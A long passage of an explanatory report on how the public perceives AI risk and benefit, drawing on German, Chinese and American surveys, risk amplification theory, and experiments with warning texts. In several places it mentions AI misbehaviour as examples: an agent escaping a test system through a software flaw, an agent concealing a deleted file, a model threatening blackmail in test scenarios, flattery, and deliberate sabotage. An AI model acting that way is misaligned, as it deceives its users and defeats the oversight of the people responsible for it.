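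The correlation between risk and benefit has another weakness as evidence for the affect heuristic, because many of the statements describe something good or bad by definition. "Destroys humanity" is a harm with no obvious benefit, and "improves our health" is a benefit with no stated harm. A careful respondent with no feelings about AI would still rate the riskier items on such a list as less beneficial. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of statements could have created spurious correlations. A list of real products, each with its own uses and dangers, might produce a weaker correlation.

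Comparing people avoids some of this problem. The researchers averaged each participant's 15 answers, and those who saw more risk in AI saw less benefit, with a correlation of −0.639. Part of this correlation could still come from which statements each participant got, since someone who happened to get warfare, crime and surveillance would tend to score high on risk and low on benefit. Age and attitudes to technology also contribute, since older people saw more risk and less benefit, while people who felt better prepared to deal with AI saw less risk and more benefit. But age, gender and two measures of readiness for technology together explained only 5.9 percent of the differences in perceived risk and 9.7 percent of those in perceived benefit, so most of the relationship must have another source. A general liking or dislike of AI is an obvious candidate.

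How likely people thought a statement was had almost no relation to its value (a correlation of 0.054) and no significant relation to its risk or benefit. People seem to have judged how bad each development would be if it came true, even though risk is usually thought to depend on probability as well. The final question explicitly asked them to assume that the development would come true. A safety finding mostly provides evidence about likelihood, for example that an AI system really will deceive its user under some conditions. These ratings suggest that such evidence could make a bad outcome seem more likely to people without changing how bad they think it would be.

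### Experts and the public

If people rely on an overall feeling because they don't know enough to judge risk and benefit separately, the inverse relationship should be weaker among experts. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) gave the same 71 statements to 119 academic AI researchers and compared their answers with those of the 1,100 Germans. Most of the researchers worked in Germany. Some were senior, but 11 claimed only basic knowledge of the field.

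| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Average risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Average benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Average value | −4.0 | −19.7 |
| Correlation between risk and benefit | −0.295 | −0.639 |
| Weight of risk in value | −0.195 | −0.361 |
| Weight of benefit in value | +0.623 | +0.703 |
| Variance in value explained | 55% | 82% |

This table compares people, whereas the earlier analysis compared statements, so the weights for the public differ between the two. Benefit mattered about three times as much as risk to the experts' overall judgement and about twice as much to the public's. The inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit was less than half as strong among the experts as among the public. The confidence intervals for the two correlations do not overlap, even though the expert sample was small.

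This fits the affect heuristic, but it does not prove that knowledge caused the difference. Brauner and colleagues found the experts through their own networks and published email addresses, and only about a quarter of those they contacted completed a usable survey. People who work in AI may also be more used to discussing its advantages and dangers separately. The group averages also fit the inverse pattern, since the group that was more positive about AI saw more benefit and less risk. Expertise seems to weaken the link between the two judgements, but it does not remove it.

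### Germany and China

A smaller comparison suggests that people in different countries may also weigh risk and benefit differently. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 52 people from Germany and 60 from China to rate the 71 statements. The Chinese participants rated the statements as less risky on average (3.5 against 18.4) and more beneficial (21.5 against 7.1). The two groups differed most on value, which the Chinese participants rated at 19.7 and the Germans at −11.9.

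Across the statements, the German participants gave more weight to benefit (+0.715) than to risk (−0.337) when judging value, much like the larger German sample. The Chinese participants weighted the two almost equally (+0.484 and −0.463). Risk and benefit explained 83.9 percent of the variance in value in the German data and 63.0 percent in the Chinese data. A statement with neutral ratings for both would have scored about 10 points above zero for value with the Chinese participants and about 10 below with the Germans, so something else was also affecting their judgement. Brauner and colleagues suggest trust in government, but they did not measure it.

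In both samples, people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit. The correlation was −0.496 for the Chinese participants and −0.342 for the Germans, the latter just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The relationship therefore doesn't seem peculiar to Germany, but these correlations aren't enough to establish that its strength differs between the two countries. The researchers recruited through personal networks, and the participants were mostly young and highly educated. On average, only about a dozen people per country rated each statement. Averages from so few people are noisy, and noise alone can lower a weight or the variance explained.

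### High hopes and high worry in the same poll

American polls seem at first to contradict the inverse relationship, because they show that hope and worry about AI are both common. In September 2026, the polling company YouGov published a report whose title sums up its results, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, but that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Pessimism outweighed optimism overall, yet people wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

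But a poll's overall percentages are not enough to show whether the people who see more risk in AI also see less benefit. In the following invented poll of 100 people, 60 expect large benefits from AI and 60 are worried about it.

| | Expect large benefits | Don't expect large benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Not worried | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A majority is hopeful and a majority is worried, but the correlation between hope and worry is −0.67, about as strong as the one in the German survey. If the same numbers of people were hopeful and worried but the two views were unrelated, 36 people would hold both. Up to 60 could hold both if hopeful people tended to be worried too. To test the inverse relationship, a pollster would have to report what share of worried respondents expect large benefits and compare it with the share among other respondents.

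The polls show that a sizeable inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit can exist even when the public as a whole still expects AI to bring benefits. The poll questions also cover specific benefits and harms, which people can judge separately. For example, someone can consistently believe that AI will speed up science and also take jobs.

The wording of a question can hide how people rate risk and benefit separately. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that more Americans expected AI to do harm than good in their day-to-day lives. This kind of question makes people weigh benefit against harm before they answer, so its result is more like the German study's value ratings than its separate ratings of risk and benefit. Someone who sees no benefit in AI can give the same answer as someone who sees a great deal of both benefit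 and harm.

More detailed questions show that people's expectations vary even within one field. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults. In June 2026, 60 percent were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 percent were comfortable. Americans were split on whether AI would make patients' health better or worse. About half thought it would harm the relationship between patients and doctors, while about three in ten thought it could improve access to care, and large shares were unsure. A single feeling about AI could push all these answers in the same direction, but it can't explain the differences between them.

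The German participants rated medical diagnosis as the most useful of all 71 developments and gave it a below-average risk rating of 20.9. Participants in Michel and Siegrist's Swiss survey saw diagnosis as the riskiest task, but they had to imagine that errors occurred, while the Germans judged the development as a whole. A safety finding may have a similar effect to the Swiss wording, because it draws attention to failure in a use that people otherwise value.

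### When the alarming behaviour also shows ability

Many safety findings contain evidence of both danger and ability. Suppose an AI agent is told to stay within a closed test system but discovers an unknown flaw in the software and uses it to get out. The escape is alarming because the agent ignored a limit, but finding the flaw shows a skill that a security team would pay for. The affect heuristic implies that readers' alarm will make the agent seem less beneficial. A reader who treats the report as information might instead decide that the agent is both more dangerous and more useful than they had thought.

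The older experiments only partly support the heuristic's prediction. In the replication, a text about high risk lowered perceived benefit by about one point on the ten-point scale, but that text stressed only risk, while the report about the agent also contains good news about what it can do. Efendic and colleagues tested something closer to such a report when they had some people in the British sample read about both risks and benefits. They left these 192 participants out of the analysis because a mixed text cannot isolate the effect of one judgement on the other.

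The 71 statements about AI provide better evidence, since some are about what AI can do and others are about losing control of it. Participants received them at random, so differences between the averages come mainly from the statements rather than from who rated them. The expert figures are less precise because only about 25 experts rated each statement.

| In ten years, AI … | Public: risk | Public: benefit | Experts: risk | Experts: benefit |
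|---|---|---|---|---|
| learns faster than humans | 34.6 | 21.6 | 8.6 | 44.4 |
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | 43.3 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 45.8 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 49.0 | 4.8 | 15.7 | 11.8 |
| can recreate itself | 51.8 | −12.7 | 60.0 | 18.7 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57.2 | −23.8 | 43.9 | −33.3 |

The public saw AI that is ahead of humans or more intelligent than them as both riskier and more useful than the average development on the list. High ability can therefore raise both perceived risk and perceived benefit, even though perceived benefit falls as perceived risk rises from one row to the next. People still gave all five developments negative value ratings, from −3.6 for AI that learns faster than humans to −45.8 for AI beyond human control.

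The experts' ratings do not follow the same steady trend. They considered AI that can recreate itself the riskiest of the five, and riskier than the public did, but still saw some benefit in it. Both groups, however, saw loss of control as risky and of little use. This makes sense even without the affect heuristic, because an AI system that no longer follows instructions is of little use to its owner, however capable it is.

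People's response to a mixed report probably depends on which part they notice. A headline about an AI system escaping will probably make readers think of lost control, which should lower the benefit they see in AI. A headline about the same system finding a flaw that human experts had missed may raise both perceived benefit and perceived risk. The ratings cannot confirm this, because people judged one short statement at a time and nobody measured how a statement changed their view of AI in general.

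Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by asking people about several kinds of benefit after they read the report. Readers who reason from the evidence may rate the agent as more skilled but less useful for work that requires obedience. They would have no reason to change their view of AI that reads X-rays. If the report lowers the perceived benefit of that AI too, a general bad feeling about AI becomes a more likely explanation. Asking only whether AI is beneficial would not reveal the difference, because a higher opinion of the agent's skill and a lower opinion of its usefulness could cancel out.

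## What does the theory predict when misaligned behaviour is reported?

People in the rating studies judged whole technologies, but a safety finding is a single event. To predict how people will respond to a finding, the theory also has to explain how an event changes their view of the technology behind it. Signal value and the social amplification of risk, two ideas from the 1980s, are attempts to do this. Researchers developed both to explain why some accidents that killed few people or nobody still had enormous consequences.

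### Three Mile Island and signal value

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The accident caused no immediate deaths, and in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) thought the radioactivity it released was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet they could think of few accidents in American history that had cost society so much. The accident devastated the utility that owned the plant. Regulation became stricter, public opposition grew, reactors worldwide operated less, and nuclear power became less viable as a long-term source of energy. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that the accident had even made people more worried about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

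A conventional risk analysis multiplies the probability of an event by the harm it does, and by that measure, Three Mile Island was a minor accident. The concept of signal value adds what people infer from an event about the future. A train crash can kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people already know that trains sometimes crash. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great concern if people take it to mean that nobody fully understands the risk or has it under control, since worse accidents may follow.

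This kind of reaction can be reasonable. Suppose people believe that a technology has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, or 10 expected deaths a year. If a malfunction that harms nobody leads them to conclude that the chance is 5 percent, their estimate rises to 50 expected deaths a year. A train crash with a typical number of deaths would not change their estimate of the risk from trains.

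Events other than accidents can carry a signal. Kasperson and colleagues listed five events with potentially high signal value, and most of them are reports, statements or resignations. The last column of this table adds an invented AI counterpart to each.

| Event | What people may conclude | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists report that chlorofluorocarbons are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared | A test reveals a new kind of deception |
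| Regulators or company officials resign for reasons of conscience | The managers are hiding the risks | A safety researcher resigns in protest |
| Waste spreads beyond a hazardous waste site | The managers are not in control | An AI agent uses systems it had no permission to enter |
| Scientists dispute whether a health study is valid | The experts do not understand the risk | Researchers disagree about whether a model really deceived anyone |
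| Regulators call the risk from a water contaminant very low compared with other risks | The managers do not care about the people who will be harmed | A company calls the behaviour very rare in ordinary use |

Kasperson and colleagues gave these as examples and did not measure how strongly people reacted to them. But the list suggests that a test result can alarm people even when no one has been harmed, and that a reassuring statement can backfire.

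Most AI safety findings involve behaviour that has harmed nobody, so they cause alarm only through their signal value, which makes them easy to dismiss. Someone who thinks researchers pushed a model into misbehaving in an artificial situation has no reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere, so the finding has almost no signal value for them.

### From the event to its ripples

Signal value describes what people conclude from an event. The social amplification of risk is the process by which media, institutions and groups increase or reduce the public response to an event as news of it spreads. Kasperson and colleagues borrowed the term from communications theory, in which a transmitter receives a message, strengthens some parts, weakens or drops others, and sends on the result. "Amplification" here therefore includes weakening a signal. They divided the process into two stages, the transfer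 of information and society's response to it.

The first stage begins when an event produces signals. Some people experience a hazard directly, but most learn about it from others. Nobody outside the laboratory directly experiences a controlled test of an AI system, so the public response depends entirely on the information that reaches people.

That information is already selective, because the people who assess a risk choose what to examine. In 1984, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on contaminated food and groundwater because the public was very worried about them. It knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source of exposure, but journalists, politicians and the public heard about the food and water from the start, and not about the emissions. AI companies make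 similar choices when they decide which behaviours to test for and which results to put in a summary.

The news then reaches what the framework calls amplification stations: the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders, public agencies, and networks of friends and colleagues. Each station selects from what it receives, interprets it and passes it on. Kasperson and colleagues thought that four attributes of the information mattered most:

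- Volume. A large number of stories can raise concern even if all of them are accurate, because they keep attention on one risk and bring earlier failures to mind.
- Dispute. When experts argue in public, people become less sure that anyone understands the hazard. If they already fear it, their concern is likely to grow.
- Dramatisation. During the Three Mile Island accident, there was a report that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days, which certainly increased fear near the plant.
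- Symbolic connotations. Nuclear energy can call up mushroom clouds, and "blackmail" calls up a human villain in a way that "unsafe behaviour in a test" does not.

*The social amplification of risk framework*, a 2022 review by Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people passed a message about a risk along a chain of ten. The message became shorter and less accurate as it went. A report about an AI model could easily lose a detail such as "in a fictional company" in this way, and readers at the end of the chain might then mistake a test for an incident. The review also cites evidence that social media, which did not exist when Kasperson and colleagues designed the framework, can amplify a risk for one audience while damping it for another.

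In the second stage, people interpret what they have heard and decide what to do. They use mental shortcuts, apply their values, and compare their impressions with those of people around them. Political groups may adopt the issue, which brings it more attention and tends to polarise opinion. Some places or products become stigmatised, and people avoid them. People may then tolerate the risk, stop using the product, protest or demand a law.

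These reactions have secondary effects, including lost sales, higher insurance costs, new regulation and distrust of institutions. They can also change the physical risk. After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants around the world shut down and restarted more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

People also notice and react to the secondary effects, which spreads the consequences further. Kasperson and colleagues compared this to the ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. The first ripple reaches the people directly affected, the next reaches a company or agency, and later ones reach the rest of the industry or even other technologies. In one of their examples, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or, a prestigious cheese, because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers were delighted at first, but worldwide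 consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than a quarter.

### How a response is damped

The same stations can also weaken a response. Kasperson and colleagues observed that the public showed relatively little interest in several well-documented hazards, including radon gas in homes, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and highly carcinogenic mould toxins in peanut butter. People need some damping because nobody could cope with daily life while reacting to every risk, but it can also allow a serious danger to grow. According to research summarised in the 2022 review, the muted response to warning signs about opioids in the United States before 2011 allowed the problem to expand into a national health emergency.

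A report about a misaligned AI system could lose attention at any station. Editors may ignore it because the paper is long and technical, or because a larger story breaks the same day. Experts may call the test contrived. Readers who have had hundreds of harmless conversations with a chatbot may find the report hard to believe, and their friends may have no interest in it. Loss of control over AI also resembles what risk researchers call systemic risks, which spread through many connected systems. Work described in the review suggests that the public generally plays down such risks because they seem distant and ambiguous and because people do not trust the scientific assessments.

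How the responsible institution behaves also affects people's reactions. *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993) reports three experiments in which people read mock news stories about an agency dealing with citizens' worries about a hazard. In two of the three experiments, readers saw more risk when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy than when it described none, although the information about the risk was the same. If this carries over to AI, two companies could publish identical test results and get different reactions because one answered its critics and the other dismissed them.

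### Explaining afterwards and predicting beforehand

The framework covers so many influences that it can explain almost any public reaction. If a safety finding causes an outcry, an analyst can point to dramatic headlines and disputes among experts; if it does not, the analyst can point to contrived tests and indifferent friends. Either explanation may be correct, but neither outcome would count against the framework, because it does not specify in advance how strong each influence is.

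The social scientists Zinn and Taylor-Gooby write in *Risk as an Interdisciplinary Research Area* that the model "has proved to have weak predictive ability". They are similarly disappointed with the psychometric approach, which researchers had hoped would let politicians and businesses predict which risks people would accept.

The framework's creators called it "fledgling" in 1988 and left open whether a full theory would ever predict particular public responses. In 2022, Kasperson and colleagues accepted that it is not a predictive theory and defended it as a way to organise evidence and find hypotheses worth testing. Researchers who applied it to opioids similarly found that it helped them arrange the history of the crisis, but not determine whether society had responded appropriately.

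Another criticism is that the word "amplification" implies a correct level of concern, set by experts, which the public then distorts. The 1988 article rejects the idea of a "true" risk, yet it opens with the question of why risks that experts consider minor cause so much concern. The problem is worse for AI because experts disagree widely about how dangerous misalignment is, so there is no agreed baseline for judging whether the public has reacted too strongly or too weakly to a finding. Researchers can still use the theory to predict whether one kind of report will alarm people more than another, or whether concern will rise or fall.

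### Six predictions

The six predictions in this table follow from the psychometric approach, the affect heuristic and social amplification. The table also gives a result that would count against each prediction.

| No. | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deception or loss of control alarms people more than an ordinary error that does equal harm | The error alarms readers as much or more |
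| 2 | An incident moves people more than a test result or a warning | A test result or warning about the same behaviour moves them as much or more |
| 3 | Raising the perceived risk of AI lowers its perceived benefit | Perceived risk rises, but perceived benefit stays the same or rises |
| 4 | Concern falls as AI becomes familiar | Concern stays level or rises among people who become more familiar with AI |
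| 5 | Support for regulation follows dread more than expected harm | People's estimates of harm predict their support at least as well as dread does |
| 6 | One firm's incident lowers trust in the whole industry | Trust falls only in the firm responsible, or its rivals gain |

Prediction 1 has the firmest basis, because lack of control is part of dread, and studies have repeatedly linked dread to higher perceived risk. Signal value also supports this prediction. When an AI agent deletes a file by mistake, people learn only that software has faults, which they already knew. If it deletes the file and hides the deletion, they also learn that they can't rely on what it reports about its work, so they may suspect earlier problems that nobody noticed.

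A fair test would use two reports that describe the same lost file at the same cost and differ only in whether the agent concealed what it had done. It would also have to measure how dangerous readers think AI is, not just how much they disapprove, since people can condemn a lie without feeling threatened by it. The prediction doesn't depend on novelty, which has proved a poor predictor of perceived risk.

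The case for prediction 2 is weaker. Kasperson and colleagues wrote that experience of dramatic accidents makes a hazard easier to remember and imagine, which raises perceived risk. An incident has real victims and usually a story journalists can tell. But their list of strong signals includes the ozone report, which was a scientific finding, so a test result can apparently be a strong signal too, and warnings have the advantage of describing larger harms.

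Comparing reactions to a real incident and a real test result would provide little evidence about the theory, because the incident will probably have had more coverage and more serious consequences. An experiment could hold the behaviour and the wording constant and change only whether the event happened in a laboratory or at a customer's company. The theory predicts that the customer version will have the larger effect.

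Prediction 3 comes from the affect heuristic, and experiments with nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives support it. Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes research by Frewer, Miles and Marsh on genetically modified food. As media attention to worrying but unpublished findings grew, people came to see more risk and less benefit in the food. Their concern appeared to fade when the coverage declined, but they still saw less benefit in the food than before at least a year after the first reports.

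This pattern supports the prediction but fits poorly with the heuristic behind it. If one overall feeling governed both judgements, they should have recovered together. Perhaps people forgot the details of the danger and kept the impression that the food was of little use. For AI, this means a survey taken soon after a safety finding could give quite different answers from one taken a year later, and researchers should track risk and benefit separately.

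Prediction 4 is the least secure of the six. It rests on the idea that new hazards worry people more than old ones and that harmless experience reassures them, as safe trips reassure drivers. But Kasperson and colleagues point out that direct experience can also be alarming, as with floods and tornadoes, and they say research still has to explain why these cases differ. Nuclear power also became much less unknown between 1978 and 2013 but remained extreme on dread. AI could likewise become part of ordinary life while people continue to dread losing control of it.

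To test whether using AI makes people less concerned about it, researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly and compare those whose use grew with those whose use did not, over the same months. Comparing users with non-users would be a poor test, because people who are less worried to begin with are more likely to use AI. Tracking only people whose use grew could also mislead, because a run of serious incidents during the study could raise everyone's concern and hide any calming effect of experience.

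Prediction 5 is that support for regulating a technology depends on how people feel about its harm, not only on how much harm they expect. Suppose technology A has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100,000 people, while technology B kills 10 people every year. Both have an expected toll of 10 deaths a year, so an analyst who considers only that number should be indifferent between them. The theory predicts more support for regulating A, because people dread that kind of hazard.

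The main evidence for the prediction is the link Slovic found between dread and the wish for strict regulation, though the 2013 results give some reason for doubt. To test the prediction for AI, a survey would have to ask respondents how many people they expect each kind of failure to harm, how much they dread it, and how strictly the government should regulate it. Dread and expected harm will overlap, because catastrophic potential is part of dread, so the useful cases are those where the two differ, such as a rare but frightening failure or a common one that nobody finds frightening.

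### Does blame spread to the industry?

Prediction 6 is based on ripples. Three Mile Island damaged the whole nuclear industry, and the recalled Swiss cheese hurt French producers. The 2022 review describes a ripple from one technology to another. In workshops with members of the British public, the controversy over fracking, a method of extracting gas from rock, made people distrust assurances about machines and processes that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Participants repeatedly said they had been told fracking was safe.

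Experiments suggest that AI failures spread in a similar way. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, on responses to failures in government services. People generalised more broadly from an algorithm's failure than from a human employee's. The researchers explain that people infer from one algorithm how others will perform.

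*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether one assistant's bad behaviour also affects how people judge others of its kind. In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about either a chatbot assistant or a human assistant at a company facing an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately damaged company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted colleagues' work. In the other, it followed normal procedure. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely that assistant, and assistants of the same kind in general, were to do various immoral things.

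Reading about one assistant's sabotage lowered participants' opinion of its whole group, whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human. After the sabotage story, they gave chatbot assistants in general an average of 3.93 for immoral behaviour, compared with 2.74 after the neutral story. For human assistants in general, the averages were 3.49 and 2.67. The increase was larger for chatbots, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

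The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs in general and humans in general. Ezal's sabotage still made participants think worse of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but it did not make them think worse of humans when Ezal was a human. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans. The comparison is a little uneven, since "humans in general" includes the participants themselves and everyone they know, and few people would change their opinion of that whole group because of one office assistant.

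Neither set of experiments tests prediction 6 directly. Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgements of AI systems, and their stories did not involve competing companies. The prediction concerns trust in firms, which people may judge separately from the AI systems. Some of the earlier research they review found that people blame a service robot less than they blame the firm that uses it. If readers blame an AI incident on one careless company, its competitors could escape the damage or even attract its customers, but every company that sells AI would suffer if readers blame AI in general.

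A survey has to name the firms to show whether an incident lowers trust only in the company involved or in others too. Suppose respondents have five AI companies in mind when they rate "the AI industry", and an incident lowers their trust in one of them by 20 points. Average trust falls by 4 points even though nobody trusts the other four any less. Only a fall in trust in the uninvolved companies would show a ripple effect. General trust in business and government would also affect how far the ripple spreads.

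### Three reports scored

Researchers can use the psychometric characteristics to rank expected reactions before running a survey. Suppose people read three reports about AI models. In the first, a model threatens to reveal an engineer's affair, as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's 2025 test scenarios. In the second, a chatbot flatters its users and praises their bad ideas. In the third, a chatbot gets the date of a historical event wrong.

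The scores below run from 1 to 7, and higher scores should mean more alarm. They are illustrative guesses, not survey results. As in the classic scale, "lack of control" means how little the person exposed could do to avoid the harm.

| | Blackmail threat | Excessive flattery | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Novelty | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Lack of control | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Number of people exposed | 2 | 6 | 6 |
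| Average | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.75 |

The blackmail threat scores low on exposure because its only target was a character in a fictional firm, while anyone who uses a chatbot can encounter flattery or factual errors. Users can discount flattery if they notice it, but many won't, so it scores higher on lack of control than a factual error such as a wrong date, which anyone can check. With equal weights, the blackmail threat ranks first, flattery second and the factual error a distant third.

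Equal weights are arbitrary, and the theory supports relying on dread and control more than on novelty. Leaving novelty out gives averages of 4.7, 4.3 and 3.0, in the same order. The weight given to exposure matters more. If dread and control share the remaining weight equally, flattery scores higher than the blackmail threat once exposure gets more than about 38 percent of the weight. Someone who cares mostly about how many people are affected today would therefore find the report of flattery more worrying.

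Signal value can change the scores. Readers who take the threat as a sign of what AI agents might do in any office would imagine many more possible victims. If this raises the threat's exposure score from 2 to 5, its average rises to 5.75. Other readers may decide the researchers forced the behaviour by leaving the model few options. If this lowers their dread score from 6 to 3, the average drops to 4.25, below that of flattery. The ranking therefore depends on whether people believe that AI behaviour in a test indicates behaviour outside it.

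## What happens in studies where people are told about AI risks or misbehaviour?

An experiment could give people a report of an AI test and ask what they conclude from it, to measure whether they take the result as a sign of how AI behaves elsewhere. Most experiments so far have instead used material such as warnings, arguments and general descriptions of AI's dangers. The largest of these, reported in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction distracts the public from the harm AI already does through biased decisions and misinformation.

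The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They ran three studies in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each study, they randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and their opening lines about catastrophic risks from AI, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite them all in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

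Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines affected some of these ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
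| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four of these would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the p-values in the last column are corrected for the number of tests.

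The headlines did make AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on the five-point scale, as it would if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one point and the rest did not move. On the ten-point scale, the effect was smaller relative to the scale's length, and after the correction it could be due to chance.

The headlines did not crowd out concern about present harms. Six of the seven effects on present harms are positive. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, and the larger third study found a slight rise instead. The affect heuristic implies that the headlines should have raised ratings of present harms too, by making people feel worse about AI overall. They did so in the first study, but not reliably in the third. In a factor analysis, ratings of the two kinds of risk also formed separate factors, so people seem to have learned something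 fairly specific from what they read.

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* most prominently reported another result, that participants worried more about present harms than about a future catastrophe. That result comes from comparing ratings of different risks, so it doesn't measure the effect of the randomly assigned headlines.

Random assignment, large samples and repetition make this the best evidence available that reading about an AI danger raises concern about it. But participants answered straight after reading, when some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The control group read nothing, so part of the effect could come from reading anything about AI. Hoes and Gilardi also recognised after the first study that their original question about capability mixed what AI would do with what it could do, because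 it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. The headlines were warnings about what AI might do one day, not findings.

### Longer texts

An American experiment from May 2024 used whole articles instead of headlines. The researchers surveyed 3,165 people from an online panel, matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. One randomly chosen group also read a mock news article about AI's benefits, and another read one about its risks. Each article was a little over 400 words long and covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. On education, for example, the benefits article said AI would give students personalised teaching, and the risks article said students might never learn to write properly.

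This table gives each article's effect compared with the group that read only the definition. All the scales run from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Benefit article | Risk article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's expected impact on jobs, health care and other areas of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no significant effect | +0.21 |
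| Trust that science solves problems | no significant effect | −0.22 |
| Belief that scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | no significant effect | +0.31 |

The figures in the second and third rows are identical, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The article on risks had at least twice the effect of the article on benefits, and only the article on risks changed views of regulation and of science in general. It reduced support for developing AI about three times as much as it increased support for regulating it, which suggests that people can become less supportive of a technology without wanting much more regulation.

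The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so its impatient members stayed in. If impatient people hold different views of AI, the groups were no longer comparable, and the measured effect may be too large or too small. Comparing the two article groups largely avoids this problem, and they differed by 1.2 points on AI's expected impact. However, the questions covered the same areas of life as the articles, so readers could answer by repeating what they had just read.

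The length of a warning may affect how people respond. In an earlier experiment, Bingaman and colleagues showed people a single sentence about AI's dangers with an image. Of those who read it, 55 percent supported AI's development, compared with 58 percent of those who didn't. But adding detail doesn't always raise concern by much. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an experiment that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025 with 403 Americans, who rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from fake videos to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). About half read a short definition of each problem, and the others also read a longer description with examples. The longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4.

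The data are too imprecise to support Travis M.'s conclusion that the extra information made no difference. The increase was not statistically significant, so its 95 percent confidence interval includes zero. If the interval is symmetrical, it also includes 0.28, the effect Hoes and Gilardi found on a scale of the same length. The experiment therefore cannot show that detail has less effect than headlines do. It also had no group that read nothing, so it tested whether adding detail to a definition raises concern, not whether learning about a problem does.

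A single argument can have an even smaller effect. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal American poll from 2024. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one of 11 arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main round, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

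One of the 11 arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. Asking people how convincing they find a text is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether it changes their minds.

The poll's first round included counterarguments, and they reversed the result. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. The sample was tiny, but the result matters because people who read about a real AI safety finding usually also hear from critics who call the test contrived or from a company that says it has fixed the problem. Nearly all the other studies here leave out the opposing view, so they may overestimate the effect of a news report.

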